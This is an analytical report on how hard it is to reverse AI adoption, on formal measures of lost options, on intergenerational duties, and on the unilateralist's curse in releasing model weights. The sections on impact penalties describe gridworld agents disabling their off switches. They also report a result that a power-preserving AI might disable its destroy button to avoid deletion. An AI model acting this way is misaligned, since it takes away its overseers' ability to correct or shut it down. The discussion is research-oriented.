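The cost rises fastest in the first few years, when most of the experienced people leave. In a real office it could jump later, because newcomers learn from experienced colleagues, and 20 people can't easily train 80. The supplier can also charge a little more each year without losing its customer.

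Some reversals can get easier with time. If more companies offer similar systems and agree on common formats, the office may find it easier to change suppliers in year ten than in year one, even as returning to work by hand becomes harder. An official who claims that the office could always stop using AI should therefore say whether they mean changing suppliers or returning to work by hand.

### Keeping reversal cheap

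A return to the old method is easiest to arrange before a system becomes routine, while the people who know that method still use it. Zhou's hospital spent three months trying software that spots polyps. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, a difference that chance could explain, and the unit didn't continue using it. Stopping would probably have been much harder after ten years.

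An organisation that adopts AI can keep some staff working without it. If the tax office kept 20 caseworkers at $60,000 each, it would pay $1.2 million a year, less the value of the cases they decided. If the office also had a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its AI system, then, ignoring the value of those cases, the arrangement would pay for itself only if the caseworkers prevented a loss of more than $24 million when that happened. A tax office might accept some late refunds instead, but a hospital's emergency department could hardly accept delays in treatment.

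Practice alone may also not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, and if Budzyń and colleagues are right about the cause, that much practice did not keep their unassisted work from getting worse. To detect a similar decline, the office would have to measure its caseworkers' accuracy before installing anything and compare their later decisions with that record.

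**Portable data.** The office can insist on regular copies of its case files, instructions and training examples in a format that other suppliers can read. Somebody has to load each copy into another system to check that it works, and each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal taxpayers' records. The copies won't include a fine-tuned model's weights if the supplier keeps those.

A second supplier protects the office only from problems that don't affect both suppliers. In June 2026 a customer could have moved from Fable 5 to one of Anthropic's older models, since the order didn't cover them. A foreign customer with two American suppliers would have been less secure, because a broader order could have cut off both. That customer might prefer to keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, but Mistral's examples for running Large 4 all use eight graphics processors, which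 would sit idle most of the time. Keeping two systems ready also means testing every change on both, and splitting the work between them may lose a volume discount.

The office can find out whether any of this works by switching the AI system off for a day. A rehearsal may reveal that a forgotten program depends on the model, or that nobody remembers the password for the old database. It also delays some taxpayers' cases. In a hospital it could hurt somebody, so a hospital might start with one department at a quiet time. One day is too short to show whether staff can keep up for a month. Staff at Tran's second hospital could have stopped using their system at any time, but nobody had the job of deciding to. The office therefore has to settle, before the first rehearsal, who may order a shutdown and who must answer a complaint that calls for one.

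## Measuring the loss of other people's options

The tax office could calculate the cost of rehiring its caseworkers. That sum would leave out what taxpayers lost when they could no longer talk to a person, because reversal cost depends on how hard an option is to restore, not on how much people wanted it. Economists and computer scientists have devised formulas for how many options people have and how much an action takes away. Most of these formulas were not designed for decisions about releasing or deleting AI models, and applying them to such decisions exposes their weaknesses.

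### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of things a person could choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three plausible axioms, or conditions that such a ranking should meet, and showed that these lead to a single rule. If #A is the number of options in set A, then

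A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if #A ≥ #B.

Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive". For example, the counting rule implies that a clinic has more freedom when a developer offers it one hosted model in ten colour schemes than when the developer offers it two different models, one of them small enough to run inside the building.

One of the axioms is that any two sets that each contain a single option offer the same freedom. A patient whose only option is an effective drug is then as free as one whose only option is a sugar pill. This is defensible, since neither patient has a choice, but together with the other axioms it implies that every option counts equally toward freedom, however trivial or vital it is.

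An obvious fix is to give more credit for options that differ from one another, but this is hard to do. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways of doing it without using anyone's preferences, and each led to an impossibility result, a proof that no ranking can meet all the conditions set for it.

Another repair uses preferences. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential to a set if removing it would leave less freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if a reasonable person might rank it best in the set. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu pool them, find the essential options in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains.

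This rule can rank collections of models in a cycle. Suppose a strong new model makes three old ones redundant but doesn't replace two specialist models, one for medicine and one for law. The three old models beat the two specialists by three to two, the specialists beat the new model by two to one, and the new model beats the three old ones by one to zero. A regulator therefore couldn't use the rule to decide which of these collections would be the worst to lose.

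### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and allowed two sets combined to be better than either alone. People who knew what they would want later would judge each set by its best item, so they would value the combined set no more than the better of the two. People who value it more are therefore unsure what they will want.

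The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's result as

V(A) = Σₛ π(s) × max{uₛ(x) : x in A}.

Here, s is a possible set of future tastes, π(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is how much the person would value option x with those tastes. The person finds out what they want before choosing, as in the calculation of quasi-option value.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a clinic will mainly want the best answers, and a 30% chance that it will mainly need to keep records in the building. A hosted model would be worth 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. An open-weight model would be worth 6 and 8. On average, the hosted model alone is worth 7.6 and the open-weight model alone 6.6. If both remain available until the clinic knows what it needs, they are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. So the clinic would lose 1.8 if the open-weight model disappeared, even though it would pick the hosted one if it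 had to choose today.

These numbers are hard to infer from people's choices. Halving π(s) and doubling uₛ leaves V(A) unchanged, so the clinic's choices between sets can't show whether it thinks a need is likely or merely important. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, reduced the problem by considering a richer range of choices, which reveal an essentially unique set of possible future tastes.

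In Kreps's formula, adding an option to a set can never lower V(A), so the formula can't describe people who want fewer options, such as Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, or a user who would rather be unable to return to a chatbot that had fed their delusions. Dekel and colleagues allow for such preferences. A bigger problem for AI decisions is that V(A) covers only the person who will be choosing. If a developer publishes a model, V(A) may rise for an extortionist, but the formula leaves out the effect on the hospital being extorted.

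### States that can no longer be reached

Computer scientists came to the problem because they wanted a machine to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it might damage. A robot told to carry a box across a room should go round a vase, even if nobody mentioned the vase. One approach is to penalise the robot for making some states of the world unreachable.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable state y is from state x as

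R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where a state is a complete description of the world, N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. The maximum is over all the ways the machine could behave. If each step is a month and γ is 0.95, a state that takes one month to restore scores 0.95, one that takes two years scores 0.29, and one that nobody can restore scores 0.

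The loss from an action is then the average fall in reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max{R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0},

where |S| is the number of states. The averaging matters. A simpler measure asks only whether the machine can get back to the baseline, and gives the maximum penalty if it can't, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. If an action makes one state in ten unreachable, relative reachability gives a loss of 0.1. If it makes six unreachable, the loss is 0.6.

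Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a box blocked the way to a goal. The machine could take a short route that pushed the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that left it movable. The machine could not restore the exact starting position after either route, so the simpler measure penalised both equally and the machine took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

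The measure gives every state equal weight, which is a problem outside a gridworld. A state that differs only in the position of a paper clip counts as much as one in which a lost model still exists. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but that would bring back the preferences the measure was meant to avoid. The exact calculation also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in a world of realistic size. Finally, the measure accounts for time but not money. If a developer deletes a model and could train a close substitute in six months, the substitute counts as equally reachable whether the training costs $1,000 or $100 million.

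### Goals that can still be met

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They give the machine a collection of extra goals and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the machine could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The machine's reward for its actual task falls by λ times the scaled penalty, where λ sets how cautious the machine should be.

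The extra goals don't have to include the right one. In their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They think this works because the abilities needed for different goals overlap. A robot that breaks expensive factory equipment makes it harder to produce nearly everything the factory's owners might want.

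The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. This matters when a machine is about to be shut down. Disabling its off switch would make it much better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not stop it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in another gridworld, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Machines disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but not when penalised for any change.

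Counting gains against an action discourages improvements. That makes sense for a machine that people want to be able to correct, but it is a strange way to judge a release, since any new abilities a researcher gained would count against publication. It also didn't always work. The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' machine disabled its off switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, and the shutdown came later.

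A more basic problem is that the Q-values measure only the machine's own abilities. If a robot locks a door that only people use, those abilities may not change. Similarly, a developer that deletes an obsolete model may lose nothing it wants, while a historian loses the only evidence of how the model behaved.

### Effects on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the machine's reward. When its task ends in state s′, it receives

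α₁ × its own reward + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

Each V is a guess at how good the final state would be for others, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and γ is a discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the machine's own task and other people's prospects matter. In a simulated workshop, a machine might finish using a hammer and keep carrying it, so nobody else could use it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues produced behaviour ranging from selfish to selfless in their gridworlds by changing the coefficients.

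The last term also has other versions. One counts only losses, by replacing V(s′) with min{V(s′), V(s₀)}, where s₀ is the starting state. Another uses the worst V that has any chance of being right, which protects against rare disasters but means that even a very unlikely V can determine the result. A one-in-a-million chance that publishing a model would ruin somebody would count as much as a certainty. A third version counts only the outcome for the person who would end up worst off.

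All of these measures depend on a sensible list of what other people might want. They don't require identifying those people, but someone has to choose which possible wants to include and how probable each one is. If the list omits what speakers of a neglected language might want, the machine will assign no value to their prospects.

### Human power

Heitzig and Potham propose the most ambitious formulas in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and in their revised theory, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want an AI system to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals people have.

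The revised calculation starts with C, the probability that a person attains a particular goal, reduced if it takes a long time. This probability allows for the person's mistakes and for how other people behave. The power of person h, measured in bits, is

Iₕ = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals the person might have and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2, which makes reliable options worth more than chancy ones. Someone who can be sure of getting either of two things has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals and an even chance of attaining each has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

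Everybody's power at one moment combines into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ),

where the sum is over people and a larger ξ protects the weakest more. Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σₜ γ^t 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ],

where t is time. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later times, while η and ρ penalise power that varies over time or is uncertain.

Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may look extreme. With ξ = 1, if one person falls from one bit to none, no gain to one other person who started with one bit can make up for it. But the protection is weak when a release affects millions of people. Raising two others from one bit each to more than two bits each would outweigh the loss. If a million others had one bit each, a gain of less than two millionths of a bit apiece would be enough. Setting ξ to 20 would protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others, but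 almost every comparison would then depend on what happens to the weakest people.

The only simulation in the two papers involved one robot and one person in a gridworld. A locked door blocked the person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour. But with only one person present, the simulation could not test how the formula shares power between people or handles someone who wants to hurt others. The 2026 paper contains proofs about simple cases and leaves further testing to a companion paper.

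Some of these proofs concern irreversible acts. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, and the robot can't undo what it does. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot should ask once.

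Another, less comfortable result is that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. An AI system built to preserve human power might therefore prevent people from deleting it.

### A researcher and a person at risk

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the formula. One researcher wants to study a model, and one other person might be harmed by its misuse. The table gives each person's chance of achieving their goals under three policies.

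| Policy | Researcher | Person exposed to misuse | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Publication | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Deletion | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The sum favours publication, because the researcher gains 0.30 compared with hosting and the other person loses 0.25. The product favours hosting, because it depends on proportional changes, so a loss counts for more when someone's chances are already poor. Looking only at the worse-off person also favours hosting. With a single goal per person, ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula for P favours hosting too, giving −2.36 for hosting, −2.90 for publication and −3.72 for deletion.

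Impact metrics measure how far a policy moves people from a baseline. With hosting as the baseline, publication raises one of the two chances by 0.30 and lowers the other by 0.25, an average size of change of 0.275. Deletion lowers one by 0.30 and raises the other by 0.05, an average of 0.175. Publication has the larger impact if gains and losses both count. If only losses count, deletion is worse, with an average loss of 0.150 compared with 0.125 for publication.

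The number of people on each side can matter more than any of this. Suppose there are n exposed people for every researcher, all with the chances in the table. The sum then favours publication if n is below 1.2, hosting if it is between 1.2 and 6, and deletion if it is above 6. With the product, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 9.4. A developer would learn more from finding out whether its model exposed two people or twenty for each one it helped than from arguing about sums and products.

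### Choosing the baseline

The sum and the product compare policies directly, but a measure of loss needs a starting point. Suppose the researcher and the exposed person would have had the same chances if the model had never existed as they have after its deletion. The average losses then depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Hosting | Publication | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
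| Publication | 0.150 | 0 | 0.300 |
| No model | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0 |

A policy that matches the baseline has a loss of zero, so choosing the baseline also decides which policy scores best. A company that uses its current hosting of a model as the baseline will find that continued hosting harms nobody, while a campaigner whose baseline is a world without the model will find that deleting it harms nobody.

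Krakovna and colleagues show that each common choice of baseline can also produce bad behaviour. The most obvious baseline is the world's starting state. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. A machine designed to preserve the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because nobody could bring it back once the customer had eaten it. Similarly, a developer that measured losses against the world as it was the day before a decision might try to stop a rival's harmless launch.

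The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the machine had never acted. This avoids the problem with the sushi but creates another. A machine earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing. Similarly, an AI system hired to recover a deleted archive could collect its fee and then delete the archive again.

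Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, provided the comparison extends far enough ahead to include delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility both worked well with this baseline in the sushi, vase and box tests. But they point out that a machine driving a car on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because if it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway. A developer could excuse retiring a model in the same way. If doing nothing means no longer paying for the servers, the service would have ended anyway, so the retirement appears to take nothing from the model's users.

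For a hosted model, the fairer baseline seems to be the service that users had good reason to expect. If the developer promised a year's notice, the baseline should include that year. For a release, the baseline should also include whatever rivals are likely to publish. Neither rule comes from the mathematics, so a developer that reports a loss should state its baseline and show how the loss changes under another reasonable one.

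### Options to harm others

Most of the formulas count an extortionist's ability to lock a hospital's files as a gain in options. Suppose the example also includes an extortionist with a 0.20 chance of success under hosting, 0.60 under publication and 0.15 under deletion. The sum now favours publication by 0.45 instead of 0.05. The product favoured hosting before, but now favours publication by 0.216 to 0.078. Heitzig and Potham's P also switches to publication. Under hosting, the extortionist has the poorest chances of anyone in the example, so a formula designed to help the weak gives the most weight to the extortionist's gain.

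This example is harsher than Heitzig and Potham's theory, in which each person has many possible goals and one criminal goal would count for little. They hypothesize, without proof, that a robot following their formula would be reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because the victims would lose power.

Excluding harmful goals from the calculation works for extortion, but a security team may need the same ability to break into a computer as a criminal does. A list of forbidden goals would also put a good deal of political judgement into what looks like arithmetic. It may be better to leave out the criminal's success and count the victims' losses in full. This still requires deciding whose success to leave out, but everyone can see that decision.

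### People not yet born

Future people cannot reveal their tastes by choosing between sets of options, so Kreps's approach does not apply to them directly. Including them in the other formulas causes a different problem, because a decision may affect how many of them will exist.

Adding a person with a 0.9 chance of attaining their goals raises the sum of everyone's chances by 0.9 and lowers the product by a tenth. The sum therefore favours larger populations, even when everyone has slightly worse prospects. Like the product, P falls whenever anyone is born, however powerful they are, because each person adds to a total that lowers P as it grows. Ten people with three bits of power each have a P of −0.32, and an eleventh lowers it to −0.46, so a robot that maximised P literally would treat that birth as a loss.

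An average would avoid both effects, but it would rise if a person with below-average prospects were never born. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying their method on a large scale is likely to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human. For most decisions about a single model, it is reasonable to treat the future population as fixed and ask only what those people could do. That assumption is only a convenience, and it would not suit a decision that might cause a catastrophe.

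### Options no one has thought of

A developer that listed its model's uses in 2024 could easily have left out a test that researchers would not devise until 2030. It would then have underestimated the loss from deleting the model.

Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and Dekel and colleagues developed the idea. People who pay to keep a larger set of options act as if they had beliefs about what they might want, even if they couldn't name the circumstances. Their willingness to pay can therefore put a value on options that nobody has described. But this measures only what people today would pay for their own flexibility, and can't include what someone in the future, such as a historian in 2060, would pay.

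Turner and colleagues' work with random goals offers some evidence that the abilities needed for different goals overlap. If they do, preserving what people need for many known purposes will also preserve much of what they need for unknown ones. This would favour keeping a model's weights together with its software and documentation, since nearly every later use would depend on them. The evidence is weak, however, because the random goals were all defined over states that the gridworld already contained, whereas a new use for an old model may depend on a technique or question that doesn't exist yet.

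### What developers can measure today

Nobody can measure a chance such as 0.60 for a real researcher with any confidence, but developers and regulators can record simpler things that are relevant to the formulas.

| Indicator | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Known holders, downloads, storage sites | Private copies, and whether anyone can run them |
| Reversal time | Time taken in a rehearsal or a past reversal | Cost, lasting harm, and whether anyone will choose to reverse |
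| Substitutes | Other models that meet a stated need on stated terms | Hidden differences, and shared causes of failure |

More copies make a published model harder to recall, but they also make a retired model harder to lose. Download counts are little help in judging whether a recall would work, because one unrecorded copy is enough to defeat it. For preservation, where the copies are matters as much as how many there are. A single fire could destroy five copies in one building, while two held by separate organisations in different countries would probably survive.

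Reversal time corresponds to N in the formula for reachability and is easiest to measure for hosted models. Anthropic could give only some of Claude Fable 5's users a date for its return, so a developer should record reversal time separately for each group of users. Even an accurate reversal time does not measure what happened in the meantime.

Counting substitutes is a practical way to ask which options are essential. The count depends on the need, so a deleted model might have twenty substitutes for writing routine code and none for research into its own behaviour. Substitutes can also disappear together. If a clinic can choose from five open-weight models but all are versions of the same original, a fault in the original may affect all five. A developer considering a release should count substitutes separately for attackers and for the people it hopes to help, since an attacker who reads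 English may have ten good substitutes when a nurse who works in a neglected language has none.

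## Who may close an option for everyone else

Counting a model's substitutes can show how much a nurse would lose if a developer deleted it, but not whether the developer was entitled to delete it. Lawyers have asked a similar question about what one generation owes the next, and philosophers about what parents owe a child.

### What one generation owes the next

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* that each generation should conserve a range of options for those that follow. Brown Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, restates the argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

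1. All generations have an equal claim to use what people inherit from the past.
2. People who did not know which generation they belonged to would want a range of options comparable to every other generation's.
3. Nobody can predict what later people will value.
4. Each generation should therefore pass on a comparable range of options, so that later people can pursue values of their own.

She calls this principle conservation of options, and adds two others. Conservation of quality means leaving the planet in no worse condition, and conservation of access means giving people fair use of what they inherit. *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* illustrates the difference between options and quality with a trust that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee exchanges them all for shares in a single oil company, the trust may keep its value but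 become far less diverse. Similarly, most of the world's software might come to run on excellent versions of one open-weight model, which would preserve quality but reduce options. The access principle would apply to a village school that can download a model but not run it.

Brown Weiss wrote about natural and cultural resources, and it is debatable whether an AI model is a cultural resource. GPT-4o, which people campaigned in 38 languages to keep, is more plausibly one than a test version that nobody outside its developer used. The third premise fits AI well because the later uses of old models are hard to foresee.

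### From a child to a public

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes how he distinguished a child's present rights, such as those to food and protection, from "autonomy rights in escrow", which adults must save until the child grows up. For example, cutting off a baby's legs violates its later right to walk about freely, although it can't yet walk. The argument can be set out like this:

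1. Adults have a right to make certain choices about their own lives.
2. A child will become an adult but cannot make those choices yet.
3. Someone can make a choice impossible before the child is old enough to make it.
4. Adults should therefore leave such choices open, unless the child's present needs require a decision now.

The exception allows a surgeon to amputate an infected leg to save the child's life. Other cases are harder. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, asks whether the principle applies to circumcising boys for non-medical reasons. According to *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, philosophers also disagree about whether and how cloning or genetic selection would threaten the right.

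The argument applies poorly to adults alive today. They can already make choices, so a developer that decides on their behalf treats them as children. If the developer wants to know whether the clinic's patients would accept some risk for better privacy, it can ask them.

A later generation is more like a child, because it can't speak for itself yet but will have its own views. Unlike a child, though, it will have many members who disagree, and an option that some of them want may endanger others. Parents also have a recognised duty to decide for their child, whereas nobody appointed an AI company to decide for the people of 2060. That gives the company a reason to avoid closing their options, but no authority to decide which options would be good for them.

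The size of the loss matters too. A child who loses both legs will be limited in almost any life they could lead, whereas a historian who can't examine one old model has one fewer source. The argument is strongest for AI decisions that would affect nearly everything later people could do, such as starting an agent that nobody can stop.

### Objections and replies

Brown Weiss accepts that every choice forecloses something. For example, covering land with solar panels prevents anyone from growing crops there while the panels remain. She requires people to maintain the diversity of resources on balance, not to preserve each one, and she counts new technology that provides substitutes. A developer could therefore delete nine of ten nearly identical models without violating her principle. She asks for extreme caution before destroying something unique, so deleting the last surviving model from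 2024 would need a much better justification.

The same reply answers the worry that conserving options would keep things as they are and leave poor people poor. But it doesn't settle how much people alive today should give up. If a developer withholds a model to protect people in 2060, the clinic's current patients go without it.

More options are not always better. Brown Weiss's *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations* argues for conserving options by preserving the kinds of diversity that make an ecosystem robust, rather than as much diversity as possible, because too much can make it unstable. For AI, three independently trained models that people can run may be more useful to later users than 300 archived files without working software.

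A more puzzling objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A large policy changes when people meet and when they conceive children, so after a century or so the people alive will be different from those who would have lived without it. Someone in 2150 who lacks an option because of a decision made in 2026 would not have been better off under a different decision, because they would never have been born. Unless their life isn't worth living, the decision doesn't seem to have harmed them.

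D'Amato (1990), in *Do we owe a Duty to Future Generations*, used this argument against Brown Weiss. He extended it to small policies, since chaos theory suggests that small changes can eventually have large effects. He argued that a policy whose only moral reason is to benefit future people defeats itself because it "destroys the very persons you claim to protect".

Brown Weiss replied that the rights belong to generations as groups, so they don't depend on which individuals are born. D'Amato doubted that a group is still the same group once every member has been replaced. Brown Weiss's *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (1990) mentions an alternative from the philosopher Bryan Norton, who thought it better to speak of duties to protect environmental systems than of rights held by people who may never exist. The philosopher Alan Carter argued that Parfit's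 objection holds only if we fail to view moral agents as individuals. Marc Davidson thinks governments are justified in acting as if future generations had rights, even before anyone has a satisfactory theory of those rights.

The most natural reply seems to be that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular, which many philosophers accept. In any case, the objection does not apply to people who are already alive. A child who is five in 2026 will be 39 in 2060, and could be the historian who needs the deleted model.

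Some options should be closed. Hardly anyone would want to leave later generations an easy way to start a pandemic. Someone who accepts either argument can reply that using such an option would destroy most of the others, so closing it helps preserve the overall range of options. This reply works for a recipe whose main use is mass killing, but it gives much less guidance about abilities that both attackers and defenders need, such as finding flaws in software.

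### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone accepted these principles, they could still disagree about a particular release. Suppose ten developers have each built an equally capable model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The most optimistic developer decides for all of them, even though none is inclined to optimism. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth.

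The unilateralist's curse is worse for publishing a model's weights than for launching a hosted model. If one of ten developers is over-optimistic and publishes, the mistake is permanent for the other nine as well.

Requiring a majority vote would greatly reduce the risk. At least six of the ten developers would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015%. Requiring all ten to agree would make a harmful release even less likely but would block beneficial releases more often. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial release to be harmful.

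| Rule | Someone publishes a harmful model | Nobody publishes a beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| More than half must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

If every developer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

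Developers that can't hold a vote can still allow for the curse. Each can imagine being the only one of the ten to publish, in which case the other nine's caution would suggest that it had overlooked something. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious a developer should be, assuming that releases are as likely to be good as bad and that everyone else reasons the same way. If a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a developer with one rival should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With three rivals, the threshold is about 1.

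### When developers make the same mistake

These figures depend on developers' errors being independent, but developers may well make the same mistakes. They read the same research and use many of the same tests. They may also consult the same AI models, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) starts from the concern that people who do so will make the same mistakes.

Suppose that half the time all ten developers rely on one test, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that at least one of them publishes a harmful model falls from 65% to about 38%, because there are fewer separate opportunities for a mistake. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.015% to 5%. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single developer would.

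Adding more voters solves less of this problem than one might expect. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that if each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Here, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the unobserved scores behind the voters' yes-or-no answers. They estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. It averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families. At that correlation, if each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong 4.9% of the time even with infinitely many voters. No one has measured this correlation for developers' release decisions, so the example only illustrates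 how large the effect could be.

Li and Hai also found that the number of votes required should rise with the loss a wrong approval would cause. In their tests, setting the threshold this way reduced losses by about 13% compared with simple majority voting, and allowing for correlation brought the total reduction to about 16%. This supports requiring more than a simple majority for an irreversible release. With independent errors, requiring seven of the ten developers to approve would cut the chance of approving a harmful release to about 0.001%, but would block a beneficial one 1.3% of the time. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, a higher threshold won't help, and they would do better to pay for a different test.

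### Publishing and deleting

Any one holder of a model can publish it for everyone, but a widely copied model is lost only if every holder deletes it. If ten holders each have an independent 10% chance of deleting their copy, the chance of losing the model is one in ten billion. If only the developer has a copy, the chance is 10%, so a closed model can be lost through one mistaken decision.

Copies can also be lost for a shared reason. Each of the ten might delete an obsolete file, believing that one of the others was keeping it. To prevent this, at least one of them would have to accept responsibility for preserving it.

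Giving full copies to more custodians makes loss less likely but publication more likely. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to encrypt the weights and divide the key into three parts, so that any two custodians can unlock the file together but none can do so alone. In the table, each custodian has a 10% chance of wrongly trying to publish the model and a separate 10% chance of wrongly destroying its copy or its part of the key.

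| Who holds the model | Wrongful publication | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with the only copy | 10% | 10% |
| Three custodians with a full copy each | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three custodians with parts of a key, any two of which open the file | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Dividing the key reduces both risks compared with giving it to a single holder, provided that the encrypted file survives and nobody keeps an unencrypted copy. It would therefore suit a retired model better than one still in use. Once two custodians unlock the file for a researcher, that researcher may be able to publish it alone.

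### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people make themselves less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, until the unilateralist's curse disappears. They recognise that history may seem to count against this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that such unilateral actions have usually been beneficial.

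This is hard to check by counting examples, because people may remember the successes better and a count doesn't show how severe some failures were. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that past societies were too deferential to authority, in which case the curse may have helped to correct that bias. If a field still discourages dissent, removing the curse alone could make its decisions worse.

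An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also raised the concern that the principle of conformity helps groups that are already powerful. The bosses of a criminal cartel might cooperate better if they followed it. A vote among ten AI developers would have a similar weakness, because all ten might profit from keeping their weights private. One developer that released its weights anyway could then be helping the clinic.

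The result therefore depends on who votes. If only organisations able to publish a powerful model can vote, those that thought such models too dangerous to build are excluded, which biases the vote towards publication. Including everyone affected seems fairer, but a majority could then accept a grave risk to a few people, which the inequality-averse measures described earlier would penalise. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

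Voters may also lack the facts. If a few scientists know how to make HIV spread through the air, asking the public whether to publish the method would reveal it. AI developers are in a better position, since outsiders can test a hosted model without receiving its weights. A full public account of the tests could still reveal something dangerous, so some voters would have to rely on a summary.

### Ways of giving people a say

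Developers and governments have several ways to involve the people affected, short of a worldwide vote.

| Method | Who has tried it | Main costs | Whose options it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision takes effect | OpenAI and Google, before retiring hosted models | Running an old model for longer, or delaying a new one | Existing users; defenders, if the notice precedes a release |
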